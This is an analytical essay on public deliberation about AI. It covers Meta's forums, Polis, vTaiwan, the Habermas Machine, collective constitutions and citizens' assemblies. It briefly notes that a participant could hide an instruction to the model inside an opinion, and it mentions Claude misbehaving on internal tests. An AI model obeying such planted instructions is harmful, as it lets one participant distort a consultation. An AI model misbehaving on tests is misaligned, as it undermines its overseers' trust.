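The best-known evidence comes from America in One Room, a poll that wasn't about AI. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, healthcare, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed them and a control group again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), they report that the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers think the event made participants more engaged in politics.

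A weekend of discussion can therefore affect people for at least a year. But someone can stay interested in politics and still return to their old view of a particular policy, so the finding doesn't show that changes in opinion about AI agents would last as long. The lab's reports on Meta's forums describe only two surveys, one before and one after the event.

Opinions about AI are also changing outside the forums. Before deliberating, 50% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 38% of a new group in 2025. That drop of about 12 points is bigger than the rise during either event, which was about five points in 2023 and nine in 2025. Meta says its 2023 results can provide "lasting direction", but those participants had been using chatbots for a year at most. The company would do better to repeat the poll.

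### Who writes the questions

Meta's AI and governance staff chose the topics for the 2023 forum with the Stanford team. Participants could say how chatbots should behave, but the forum's main question assumed that companies would keep building them. The later forums on agents and glasses had a similar focus. So although participants usually left with a better opinion of AI, their answers don't contradict the polls in which most Americans want AI to slow down. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies how organisers set the agenda for citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies also limit what deliberation can achieve before they choose participants.

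Narrow questions like "should the user approve each purchase?" do have an advantage over broad ones like "should AI slow down?", because a product team can put the answers directly into a design. Participants can also reject the options they are given, as most did with the option of having no rules for wearing AI glasses in public. Organisers could keep the narrow questions and let an independent body or the participants add a few that the sponsor would rather not ask.

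A sponsor can also influence the result through the briefing. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums, more people thought AI had a positive impact after the event than before. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. These results suit Meta's interests because it sells AI. In the glasses forum, 20% of the Americans agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

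However, participants also became more critical of some aspects of AI. In 2023, the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. In 2025, opposition to glasses that record on their own rose by 18 points. A purely promotional briefing would probably not have had these effects.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) points out that a change of opinion could come from careful thought or from steering. In that experiment, some people prepared for a group discussion using an AI tool and others prepared differently. Opinions shifted by a similar amount in every condition, which suggests that the tool wasn't steering people. Organisers could test briefings the same way, by giving half the groups a pack written by the sponsor's critics. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the choice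 of briefing probably mattered little.

### Who turns up, and who never deliberates

Only about 9% of the people YouGov surveyed for the 2023 forum took part in it. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes an Indian poll on AI in which 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the second survey. Chang and colleagues weighted their results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say the results therefore apply to each country's general population. That claim is too strong, because weighting, like balancing the membership of a citizens' assembly, can't make up for the absence of people who weren't interested.

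The control group in 2023 had also volunteered, so finding that participants resemble it doesn't rule out self-selection bias. A better test would compare the participants' first answers with those of the nearly 11,000 people who took the same survey but weren't interested in the forum. Similar answers would make self-selection less of a concern.

Even a perfectly representative group has an experience that the rest of the public doesn't share. If 500 people decide after six hours that they would let an AI agent handle their money under certain conditions, politicians still answer to millions of voters who have never considered those conditions. Supporters of the method hope to involve far more people, and running the discussions with software makes this cheaper. In December 2025, the lab also reached a more influential audience by co-hosting a symposium in Washington on public attitudes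 to AI. The Hoover Institution, another host, counted fifty attendees, including two members of Congress.

AI agents could also deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* reports that participants in a study of 746 people preferred having such an agent to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather take part themselves. Agents also had more influence if their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, which would favor people who know how to write instructions. And people represented by agents wouldn't hear the arguments themselves, so using agents would increase the number of people represented but not the number who have thought the question through.

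### What rivals learn by listening together

Before the Industry-Wide Forum, the lab said the event would help companies learn what users want, build trust with them and improve relations across the industry in support of shared standards (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). Only the hope for shared standards bears on coordination. Unlike private surveys, a joint forum makes it common knowledge among the companies that people want to approve an agent's final action. The approval step could also serve as a focal point for coordination.

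This might be enough when the public wants something that is also in the companies' interests. If customers prefer agents that ask before spending money, each company has a reason to build them that way whatever its rivals do. The companies would end up with similar products without having to trust each other.

But customers may not choose what they recommended in the forum. Someone who told the forum they wanted to approve every purchase might later pick a faster agent that doesn't ask. Each company would then be tempted to drop the approval step, and would expect its rivals to be tempted too. A company that knew what the public wanted still wouldn't know what its rivals were about to do. Siu (2025) similarly says in *Let the Public Govern AI* that competition often leads companies to put speed and innovation ahead of users' preferences. She concludes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough"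 and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to use public deliberation.

The six companies did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the lab doesn't say in its announcements that any of the six promised to act on the results. The companies received a set of opinions instead of an agreed text they could sign. To get closer to a commitment, the lab could ask each company to state publicly, before the second survey, what it would change, and by what date, if two thirds of participants wanted an approval step. Anyone could then try to buy something through each company's agent and see whether it asked for approval first.

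## Turning many preferences into one text

After the Industry-Wide Forum, six companies had survey results but no text to sign. Such a text has to combine many people's views into a few sentences that most of them accept and that someone could follow or break. Part of the difficulty is logical and remains even when everyone is honest and well informed.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to advise an AI company on whether to pause. They agree that it should pause if and only if the risk is serious and its rivals would comply with a joint pause.

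| | Is the risk serious? | Would rivals comply? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody has made a mistake, yet in a report of the three majority views, the company would read that both conditions for pausing hold and that it shouldn't pause. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that it isn't limited to majority voting. Any rule that accepts every combination of consistent opinions, counts everyone equally and treats all the questions alike will, for some combination, produce contradictory answers or leave a question unanswered.

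Organisers can avoid the contradiction by putting only some of the questions to a vote. If members vote only on the two conditions and the organisers derive the recommendation from the results, the group recommends a pause, but if members vote only on the pause, the group rejects it. Both procedures are defensible, so whoever designs the ballot can decide the outcome. Citizens' assemblies that vote on their recommendations one at a time can run into the same problem.

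Another way to avoid contradiction is to require more than a simple majority. A consistent person can accept at most two of the statements "the risk is serious", "rivals would comply" and "the company shouldn't pause". Average support for the three therefore can't exceed two thirds, and a rule that requires more than two thirds can never pass them all. In this example it passes none of them, so the group's position is consistent but empty. Most of the software that people now use to combine opinions takes roughly this approach, keeping what nearly everyone accepts and dropping the rest.

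### How Polis looks for common ground

Polis is free software that lets thousands of people comment on an issue without reading thousands of comments. Its developers describe the process in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). An organiser posts a question and a few "seed" statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements for others to vote on.

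The software chooses the next statement to show partly at random, giving more weight to statements that have support, help to tell participants apart, or are new. All else being equal, a statement with no votes gets 81 times the weight of one with very many votes, so ideas from people who join late have a chance of being seen.

It then builds a table of everyone's votes, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, leaving out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. If someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills in that statement's average vote. It uses the table to draw a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together. Participants don't have to say which camp they belong to, because the software divides them into two to five groups based on the map, choosing the number that separates the groups most clearly.

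For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement. It adds one to the number who agreed, then divides by the number of votes plus two. If eight of ten voters in a group agreed, the estimate is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. The additions keep a statement from looking unanimous when only two members have voted and both agreed. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score for cross-group agreement.

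| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 90% | 20% | 66.7% | 0.162 |
| Second statement | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.275 |

The first statement has more support on average, assuming the groups are the same size, but the second scores much higher because no group rejects it. The score is therefore useful for finding text that opposing camps could both accept. However, it depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different consultations aren't comparable. The score also ignores group size, so a small group that the software recognises can give a statement a low score by rejecting it, while a larger minority spread evenly across the groups gets no special protection.

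The result therefore depends on how the software groups people. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of a Taiwanese debate about Uber, found that Polis sorted participants into supporters and opponents, even though their comments were more nuanced and left room for dialogue.

### Why Taiwan stopped using vTaiwan for major decisions

That debate was the first test of vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic-minded programmers built around Polis at a minister's request. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, dates the debate to August 2015. MIT Technology Review reports that participants gradually reworded their statements to win more votes and ended up with seven that almost everyone supported. One was that drivers should be allowed to work for several fleets and platforms. Audrey Tang took the seven into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government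 then adopted rules along the same lines. Polis produced an agenda, but people with the power to obstruct the rules still had to negotiate over it.

By its own count, which Democracy Technologies repeats, vTaiwan handled 26 issues between 2015 and 2018, and 80% of them (about 21) led to decisive government action. That is an impressive record for a volunteer project, but according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*, government departments had asked for the Uber consultation. Officials who ask for advice are more likely to be ready to act. The organisers also concentrated on issues with an online component, where Taiwan's programmers had expertise and the old industries may have had less influence over the rules.

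Some accounts of vTaiwan inflate this record. Noveck writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that more than 200,000 people helped craft 26 pieces of national legislation. Democracy Technologies gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020, and many people on a mailing list never take part. If only 80% of the 26 issues led to action, the number of laws can't be 26 either.

Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that the platform hasn't been used for any major decision since 2018. He explains that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government doesn't have to adopt the results. South Korea's government, by contrast, gave its citizens' panel on nuclear reactors a mandate before the panel met.

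The method stayed in use after the platform declined. In a SayIt interview (2020), an official says that a civil-service network modelled on vTaiwan had handled 60 cases, about two a month, with career officials running most of the discussions. The government also has a petition site called Join. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that a group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 signatures there in two weeks on a petition to lift restrictions on menstrual cups, and that the authorities agreed in March 2017. Taiwan thus moved public consultation into the government, where officials could act on it more easily, but the independent process that had made it famous lost its influence.

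### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only pick out sentences that participants have written. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that writes new ones, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public reasoning. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts several group statements from these, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the most promising draft, and the system revises it.

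*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 British participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, modestly above the roughly 50% expected if the two were equally good. The system's main advantage is that it could write statements for thousands of groups at once.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, even after allowing for the extra time people had put into them, and that the groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after members submitted criticisms, the system gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

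That extra weight could reassure people who fear that the majority will ignore them, but it also rewards complaining. Someone who could live with a statement about pausing AI might criticize it anyway to pull the next version in their direction. Companies negotiating over a real pause would have much more to gain from doing this than paid participants in an experiment.

Some critics object to consensus as an aim. The philosopher Volpe argues that a system which searches for consensus rests on a misreading of Habermas, who never said that discussion should be steered towards agreement. Palomo Hernández makes the related point that every technical choice, including what the model maximises, reflects a view of what deliberation is for. These are good reasons to let groups end in disagreement, but they are weaker when participants have already chosen consensus by coming together to write a joint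 text.

The people who agree to use such a system may also be unrepresentative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run consultation on AI policy could therefore lose many of the people most likely to oppose the technology.

An AI mediator saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read drafts, write criticisms and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to solve this by having AI representatives do that work for them. However, a person whose representative accepted a compromise may not feel bound by it, or even know about it.

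### Several statements instead of one

Some disagreements are too deep for one statement to represent everyone honestly. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a short list of statements instead, in which each sizeable group with a shared view gets its own. If 100 people are to have five statements, any 20 who agree with each other are entitled to one. If 60 want to pause AI, 40 want to carry on, and each camp is united, a fair list has three statements for the first camp and two for the second.

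To build the list, a language model drafts statements that a given set of people should like and predicts how much each participant would like a statement they haven't seen. In a trial, the researchers used this method to reduce the free-text opinions of 100 people to five statements. The procedure looks for a statement that about 20 people rate highly, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

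If the model did both jobs perfectly, the method would mathematically guarantee that, by the standard it uses, no group of 20 could point to a missing statement that all of them would have liked better. Real models make mistakes, so the follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), derives guarantees that weaken as the model's answers become less accurate. Organisers could estimate that accuracy by asking some participants to rate the statements themselves. The original procedure also limits the number of participants in practice, because it puts everyone's opinion into a single prompt.

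The guarantee does little for small minorities. People who make up 2% of the participants would be sure of a statement only on a list of 50. A list also can't replace an agreement, since its statements may contradict each other. A list would be most useful before a negotiation, because each side would learn the views of the people it has to win over.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

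Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has trained its models with a written account of how they should behave, which it calls a constitution. In its original technique, the model compares pairs of possible answers, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns from those choices. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether members of the public could supply the principles.

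The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. But it screened out anyone who hadn't heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

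Turning the statements into a constitution took several rounds of human judgement:

1. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275.
2. The team ranked these by cross-group agreement. Polis had found two groups.
3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
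4. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The rule is strict, since a statement needed at least 72.3% support in both groups. Because this is above two thirds, no three principles could contradict each other as Ana, Ben and Chloe's majorities did, if everyone had voted on all of them and answered consistently. But the objection holds for minorities scattered across the groups, because a statement would still have qualified if nearly 15% of each group had opposed it.

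Principles can also conflict without contradicting each other. For example, a frank answer may not be the friendliest one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad. To find out whether the differences mattered, the team trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same.

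| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, relative rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, relative rating | 0 | 22 |

Only the last difference in the table is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is small. On this scale, a 22-point lead means people would prefer the answer from Anthropic's version about 53% of the time. The public's version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's concern with it.

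The public's version was also slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If they are right, the model's impartiality made it resemble the public less.

The experiment shows that a public text can change a model without making it noticeably less capable, but the team had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the text. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had still not investigated whether such models follow individual principles. This is a serious gap for a text that is supposed to bind someone.

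### What the companies did next

Anthropic adopted very little of the public's constitution. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers, and Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Neither the document nor Anthropic's description of this feedback mentions a public vote. The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to repeat, because people can vote on separate sentences much more easily than on a long argument.

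*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's later talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 selected religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these talks "might inform" the constitution. One conversation, about how mentors help people act on their values, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude then misbehaved much less on several internal tests. The talks have therefore influenced research, but the participants have no say over which ideas Anthropic takes up. Lawfare raises the question of whether outsiders will ever have meaningful authority to amend the document.

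Anthropic has also interviewed far more people than took part in the constitution project. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that Claude conducted with 80,508 of its users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, during one week in December 2025. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. People had 2.3 separate worries on average. The most common were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%), while 7% mentioned AI escaping control or similar dangers.

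These users already liked Claude enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears, so the results are probably skewed towards optimism. Some of their concerns also conflicted, with 12% worried that AI was too restricted and 11% that it was too agreeable. In an interview, each person can explain what they want but isn't asked to respond to what others want, so the interviews produced no shared text, even with 80 times as many people as the constitution project. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The specific results it lists are further research, including a study of users' wellbeing, and work with partners that was already under way.

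OpenAI has gone further in changing its rules, although it took two years. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The team behind generative social choice received one grant, and vTaiwan shared another. OpenAI then set up its own team to continue the work. In early 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

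The results appeared that August in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 difficult prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models, and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, since OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

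Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and sent them for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected others. This is real uptake, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the data and admitting that it rejected some proposals. But the participants never saw the proposals that OpenAI drew from their answers. They had given opinions on examples, and OpenAI decided what general rule those opinions supported. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback.

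Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, has less evidence of uptake. According to its announcement, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the organisation linked one round to the Industry-Wide Forum and asked how much people would trust AI agents to act for them. It reports that 31.9% of people in Asia trusted AI companies, which it considers high, and that trust in government was lower there, while Europe showed the reverse pattern. A developer could use this to decide where users will want more official oversight, but no company promises to do so in the announcement.

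### Agreement that comes from the wording

Any method that rewards broad support will tend to reward vagueness. People who want to halt AI research and people who want to speed it up can both endorse "AI should benefit everyone". Huang and colleagues found that their participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. That may reflect real agreement, but many of the statements were easy to accept. One seed statement, for example, said that the AI shouldn't say racist or sexist things.

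Disagreements were easier to see in OpenAI's project, where participants judged specific answers. The two projects asked different people about different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. Organisers could test whether people who endorse a principle agree on how to apply it by giving them all the same ten cases and asking what the principle requires in each. If their answers split evenly, they agree on the principle's wording but on little about what it means in practice.

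### Who checks the summary

Language models can also make people appear to agree when they don't. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that they tend to smooth over disputes, drop unusual views and adopt the framing of the language most participants used. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might file these under "community impact", and neither the 200 people nor the organisers would easily notice. This is plausible, because a summary can leave out 2% of the comments and still describe most of them accurately.

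*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that limits on how much text a model could take in significantly affected the quality of its results. Newer models can read far more at once, so this is now less of a constraint. The results also depend on whoever designs the analysis, which is harder to fix. In Anthropic's interview study, Claude asked the questions, sorted the answers and picked out quotations. In one analysis, 27% of people worried about unreliability, while in another, 37% raised it as a harm. Both figures can be right, since the first came from answers to a question about concerns and the second from the whole interview, but each would give a reader a different impression.

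OpenAI compared two ways of proposing changes to its rules, one led by a researcher and the other fully automated. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people wanted the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. It could handle far more people, but its proposals could change depending on which model ran it.

Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system classified their contributions and letting them object. Organisers could also rerun the analysis with another company's model and have people check a random sample that includes plenty of unusual answers. When the text is about AI companies, at least one of the models should come from a company that the text wouldn't bind.

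### How to rig a consultation

A determined minority can distort Polis's results. Suppose a statement calling for safety inspections has 80% support in each of two groups and scores 0.64. An industry lobby then signs up enough accounts, voting in unison, for the software to classify them as a third group, only 5% of which supports inspections. The score falls to 0.032, even if the third group is smaller than either of the others. Recruiting participants by lottery and checking their identities would largely prevent this, but it would also close the consultation to everyone who wasn't selected.

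In systems that read free text, a participant could also hide an instruction to the model in an opinion, or gain influence by writing more than everyone else. Wordier AI agents had an advantage in the 746-person policy experiment. Length limits would help with the second problem.

Organisers have more power than any participant, because they choose the seed statements, moderate the rest and set the cut-off. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so others can see what a different cut-off would have done. Without such openness, outsiders would struggle to tell an honest consultation from a rigged one.

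### A text that someone could break

A text is useful for coordination only if it specifies who will do what, by when, and how others will know whether they did it. Few of the statements these methods produce are nearly that specific.

| Text | Who acts | What they must do | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime" (vTaiwan) | The government | Unclear, because people disagree about what is fair | None | None |
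| "Private passenger vehicles should be registered" (vTaiwan) | Owners, presumably | Register their vehicles | None | Check the register |
| "Choose the response that is most friendly" (public constitution) | The AI model | Prefer friendlier answers | Every time it answers | Compare answers, if people can agree on which is friendlier |
| From 1 July 2027, six named companies will give a national testing institute access to each new model 30 days before release, and the institute will publish the dates (illustrative) | Six companies | Give access | 30 days before each release | Compare two published dates |

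The last text is much easier to enforce but much harder to agree on. Suppose 90% of people in each of two groups agree that outside experts should test AI models before release. That statement scores 0.81. Once the text names the institute and the 30 days, support in one group might fall to 60%, and the score to 0.54. Organisers who rank all the statements together will therefore keep choosing the vague one. They could avoid this by scoring only statements that have an actor, an action, a date and a test, and setting the others aside or sending them back for rewriting.

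Better drafting can sometimes win support as well. Ben opposed the pause only because he expected rivals to cheat. The text could commit the company to pausing on 1 March if all its rivals have signed the same promise and let inspectors in by then. It could also allow the company to resume if the inspectors catch a rival training a new model. Ben and Ana can both accept that. Chloe still thinks the risk is too small to justify a pause, but the vote is now two to one in favour, and nobody has to settle beforehand whether the rivals would comply.

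## What happens to the recommendations of citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly depends on others to carry out even its precise recommendations. Its members can recommend that experts test every AI model before its release, but they can't pass the law, pay the experts or fine a company that refuses. The minister who receives the recommendation may adopt it, weaken it, ignore it, or reply that the government was already doing it. Ministers often give that last reply, which makes assemblies look more influential than they are.

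### From the question to the reply

An assembly starts with a remit, the question the authority wants its members to answer. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė advise authorities to make it narrow enough to keep members on topic, broad enough to allow many answers, and explicit about the trade-offs. The wording affects the answers. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, points out that people asked by a government for solutions to the climate crisis are unlikely to suggest doing less about it. Members of Finland's climate assembly, who judged the government's proposals instead of writing their own, were less ambitious, though they had also heard less about how serious the problem was. An assembly on how to prevent AI disasters would probably propose more restrictions than one on how to make the most of AI.

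Members then hear from experts and interest groups. In Ireland's assembly of 2016–18, the public sent in so many submissions on abortion that members received a random sample of 300. The choice of speakers can draw criticism later. Some people Pfeffer's team interviewed about the French climate convention complained that its members had heard too little from business, which helped opponents argue that the members had overlooked the costs.

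Citizens' assemblies also differ in who drafts their recommendations. In Ireland, the assembly's staff drafted the report with members' input, then sent it to a small group of members and finally to all members for approval. In France, lawyers helped members write proposals that parliament could debate directly, which left officials less room to reinterpret them.

A common rule of thumb is that about 80% of members should be able to live with a recommendation. The French convention was less strict. *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations* reports that members adopted 149 recommendations in June 2020, and that a plan to cut the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h passed with only 60% support. President Emmanuel Macron rejected the plan soon afterwards.

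Finally, the authority replies. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė have data on this for about 100 processes. In two thirds of them, officials discussed the recommendations with participants in person, and in a quarter, they contacted participants directly to tell them what the authority had decided. Melbourne's city council gave an unusually full reply to 43 residents who advised it on a ten-year, A$5 billion plan in 2014. It took seven months to reply, accepted ten of their 11 recommendations, and published them in the residents' own words with an explanation of its decisions. DemNext's *After the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends that authorities also report on their progress after three months and then every six months.

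### Ireland's abortion referendum

Ireland's constitution had banned abortion in almost all circumstances since 1983. According to Pfeffer, politicians widely accepted that the law had to change but feared a backlash from voters. They gave the question to a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people, who recommended changing the ban and holding a referendum, which any change to the Irish constitution requires. Nearly two thirds of the members also thought abortion should be legal for any reason. A cross-party parliamentary committee then considered the recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

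It is hard to know how many votes the assembly changed. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite an exit poll in which two thirds of voters knew about it, but voters who knew about it didn't necessarily follow its advice, and campaigners had been working towards this result for decades. The assembly probably had more effect on politicians, who could share the responsibility with well-informed citizens. Their position resembled a stag hunt, because many would gladly have acted together but few wanted to go first.

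Experiments also suggest that an assembly's endorsement isn't especially persuasive to people who weren't there. In four studies in the United States and Germany, Pfeffer and two colleagues told some people that a citizens' assembly had endorsed a carbon tax, and others that the government, environmental groups or scientists had. When the tax would cost a household about $50 a month, support rose whoever had endorsed it. Scientists had the largest effect, and the assembly did no better than the government. When the revenue would go to poorer households, endorsements increased both support and opposition.

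If assemblies help mainly by protecting politicians from voters, they may help less with AI. In the five American polls that Hendrix compared, majorities already thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A politician who hesitates to restrict it is probably less worried about a public backlash than about upsetting the industry or falling behind another country, and an assembly of voters doesn't remove either of those worries.

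### Three ways to count the French results

Macron set up the French climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends to work out how to cut emissions by 40% by 2030 in a socially just way. Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". Members also chose the legal route for their proposals, such as a regulation or an act of parliament (Gougou and Persico, 2020, *Deciding Together*).

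Observers disagree about what came of the French climate convention. European Alternatives, a campaigning organisation, concluded from the climate law that parliament debated in 2021 that the government had watered down most of the proposals. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) had several more years of policy to examine in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*. Pfeffer's team asked the harder question of whether the government would have made the same decisions if the convention had never met.

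| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Alternatives | Proposals that the 2021 law effectively carried out | 15, or under 10% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Recommendations implemented | 20% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Recommendations implemented in a modified form | 51% |
| Pfeffer | Recommendations that changed a decision | 48, or 33% |

Whether a recommendation counts as adopted depends largely on how a researcher treats partial adoption. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The final rule applied only where the train took less than two and a half hours, which covered just a few routes. It is reasonable for a campaigner to call that a failure and for a policy researcher to call it a modified success.

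The last two counts are compatible because they measure different things. If both are right, the government carried out some version of 71% of the recommendations, but the convention demonstrably made a difference to only 33%. For the remaining 38%, either the government would have acted anyway or the evidence of influence was too weak to count.

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government was also selective, favouring incentives over regulation and responding better to detailed proposals than to vague ones. The preference for incentives is understandable, since a subsidy for insulating homes upsets fewer people than a ban on renting out cold ones. Einhauser (2025), in *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, cites similar findings from research on local participation in Spain, which linked the fate of proposals to their cost and how far they challenged existing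 practice. An assembly on AI should therefore expect a government to pay for safety research well before it forbids a company to release a model.

Detail may have helped because it left officials less to decide. But lawyers and members may also have put the most work into proposals that already looked achievable, in which case the detail was partly a sign that those proposals were likely to succeed anyway.

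### How the convention changed decisions

The clearest example is the convention's proposal to limit building on open land. It led to a law requiring France to halve the rate at which it builds on such land, compared with the previous ten years, and to reach a net rate of zero by 2050. Officials told Pfeffer's team that the environment ministry had long been losing the argument for limiting such building, and that the recommendation strengthened the government's position against mayors and businesses. One source said it had moved the debate forward by ten years.

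The convention helped in this case by strengthening people inside the government who already agreed with it, and most of its influence worked this way. Across all the assemblies Pfeffer's team studied, recommendations sped up or reinforced an existing plan in 29 cases and added something substantial to one in another 29, though some cases counted as both. They introduced an idea that policymakers hadn't seriously considered in eight cases and broke a political deadlock in seven. They did not make a government abandon a plan or reverse its position in any case.

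Critics complained that the French convention produced nothing new. IDDRI, a French research institute on sustainable development, answered that the main challenge was never to invent new solutions, and that members had asked why governments weren't carrying out the ones they already knew about. This is a good defence, but it shows the limits of the method. An assembly might help a ministry that already wants to license AI developers win its argument with the economy ministry. But if the whole government is determined to build AI as fast as possible, these cases offer no example of an assembly stopping it.

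Macron's promise allowed journalists, campaigners and opposition parties to accuse the government of breaking its word each time it weakened a proposal. According to Pfeffer, this pressure increased the convention's influence, but the constant criticism also convinced much of the public that the convention had achieved little.

### Claiming credit for existing plans

Of the six climate assemblies that Pfeffer's team studied, France's was the exception. The six assemblies made 488 recommendations in total, of which 67% went further than existing policy and only one was weaker.

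| Assembly | Who started it | Its role | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | The president | Propose laws and regulations | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | A citizens' initiative, then the city government | Contribute to a policy revision | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | A citizens' initiative, then the government | Advise the government | 1 (1%) |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | Help parliament hold the government to account | 0 |
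| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament | Advise the government | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | A civil society group | Influence the next coalition agreement | 0 |

Berlin's government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations, but Pfeffer's team found that only two had made a difference. In many replies, governments presented things they already did or planned to do as a response to the citizens. Many recommendations did match existing policy, so the officials weren't necessarily being dishonest. Members might have proposed more ambitious measures if someone had told them what the government was already planning.

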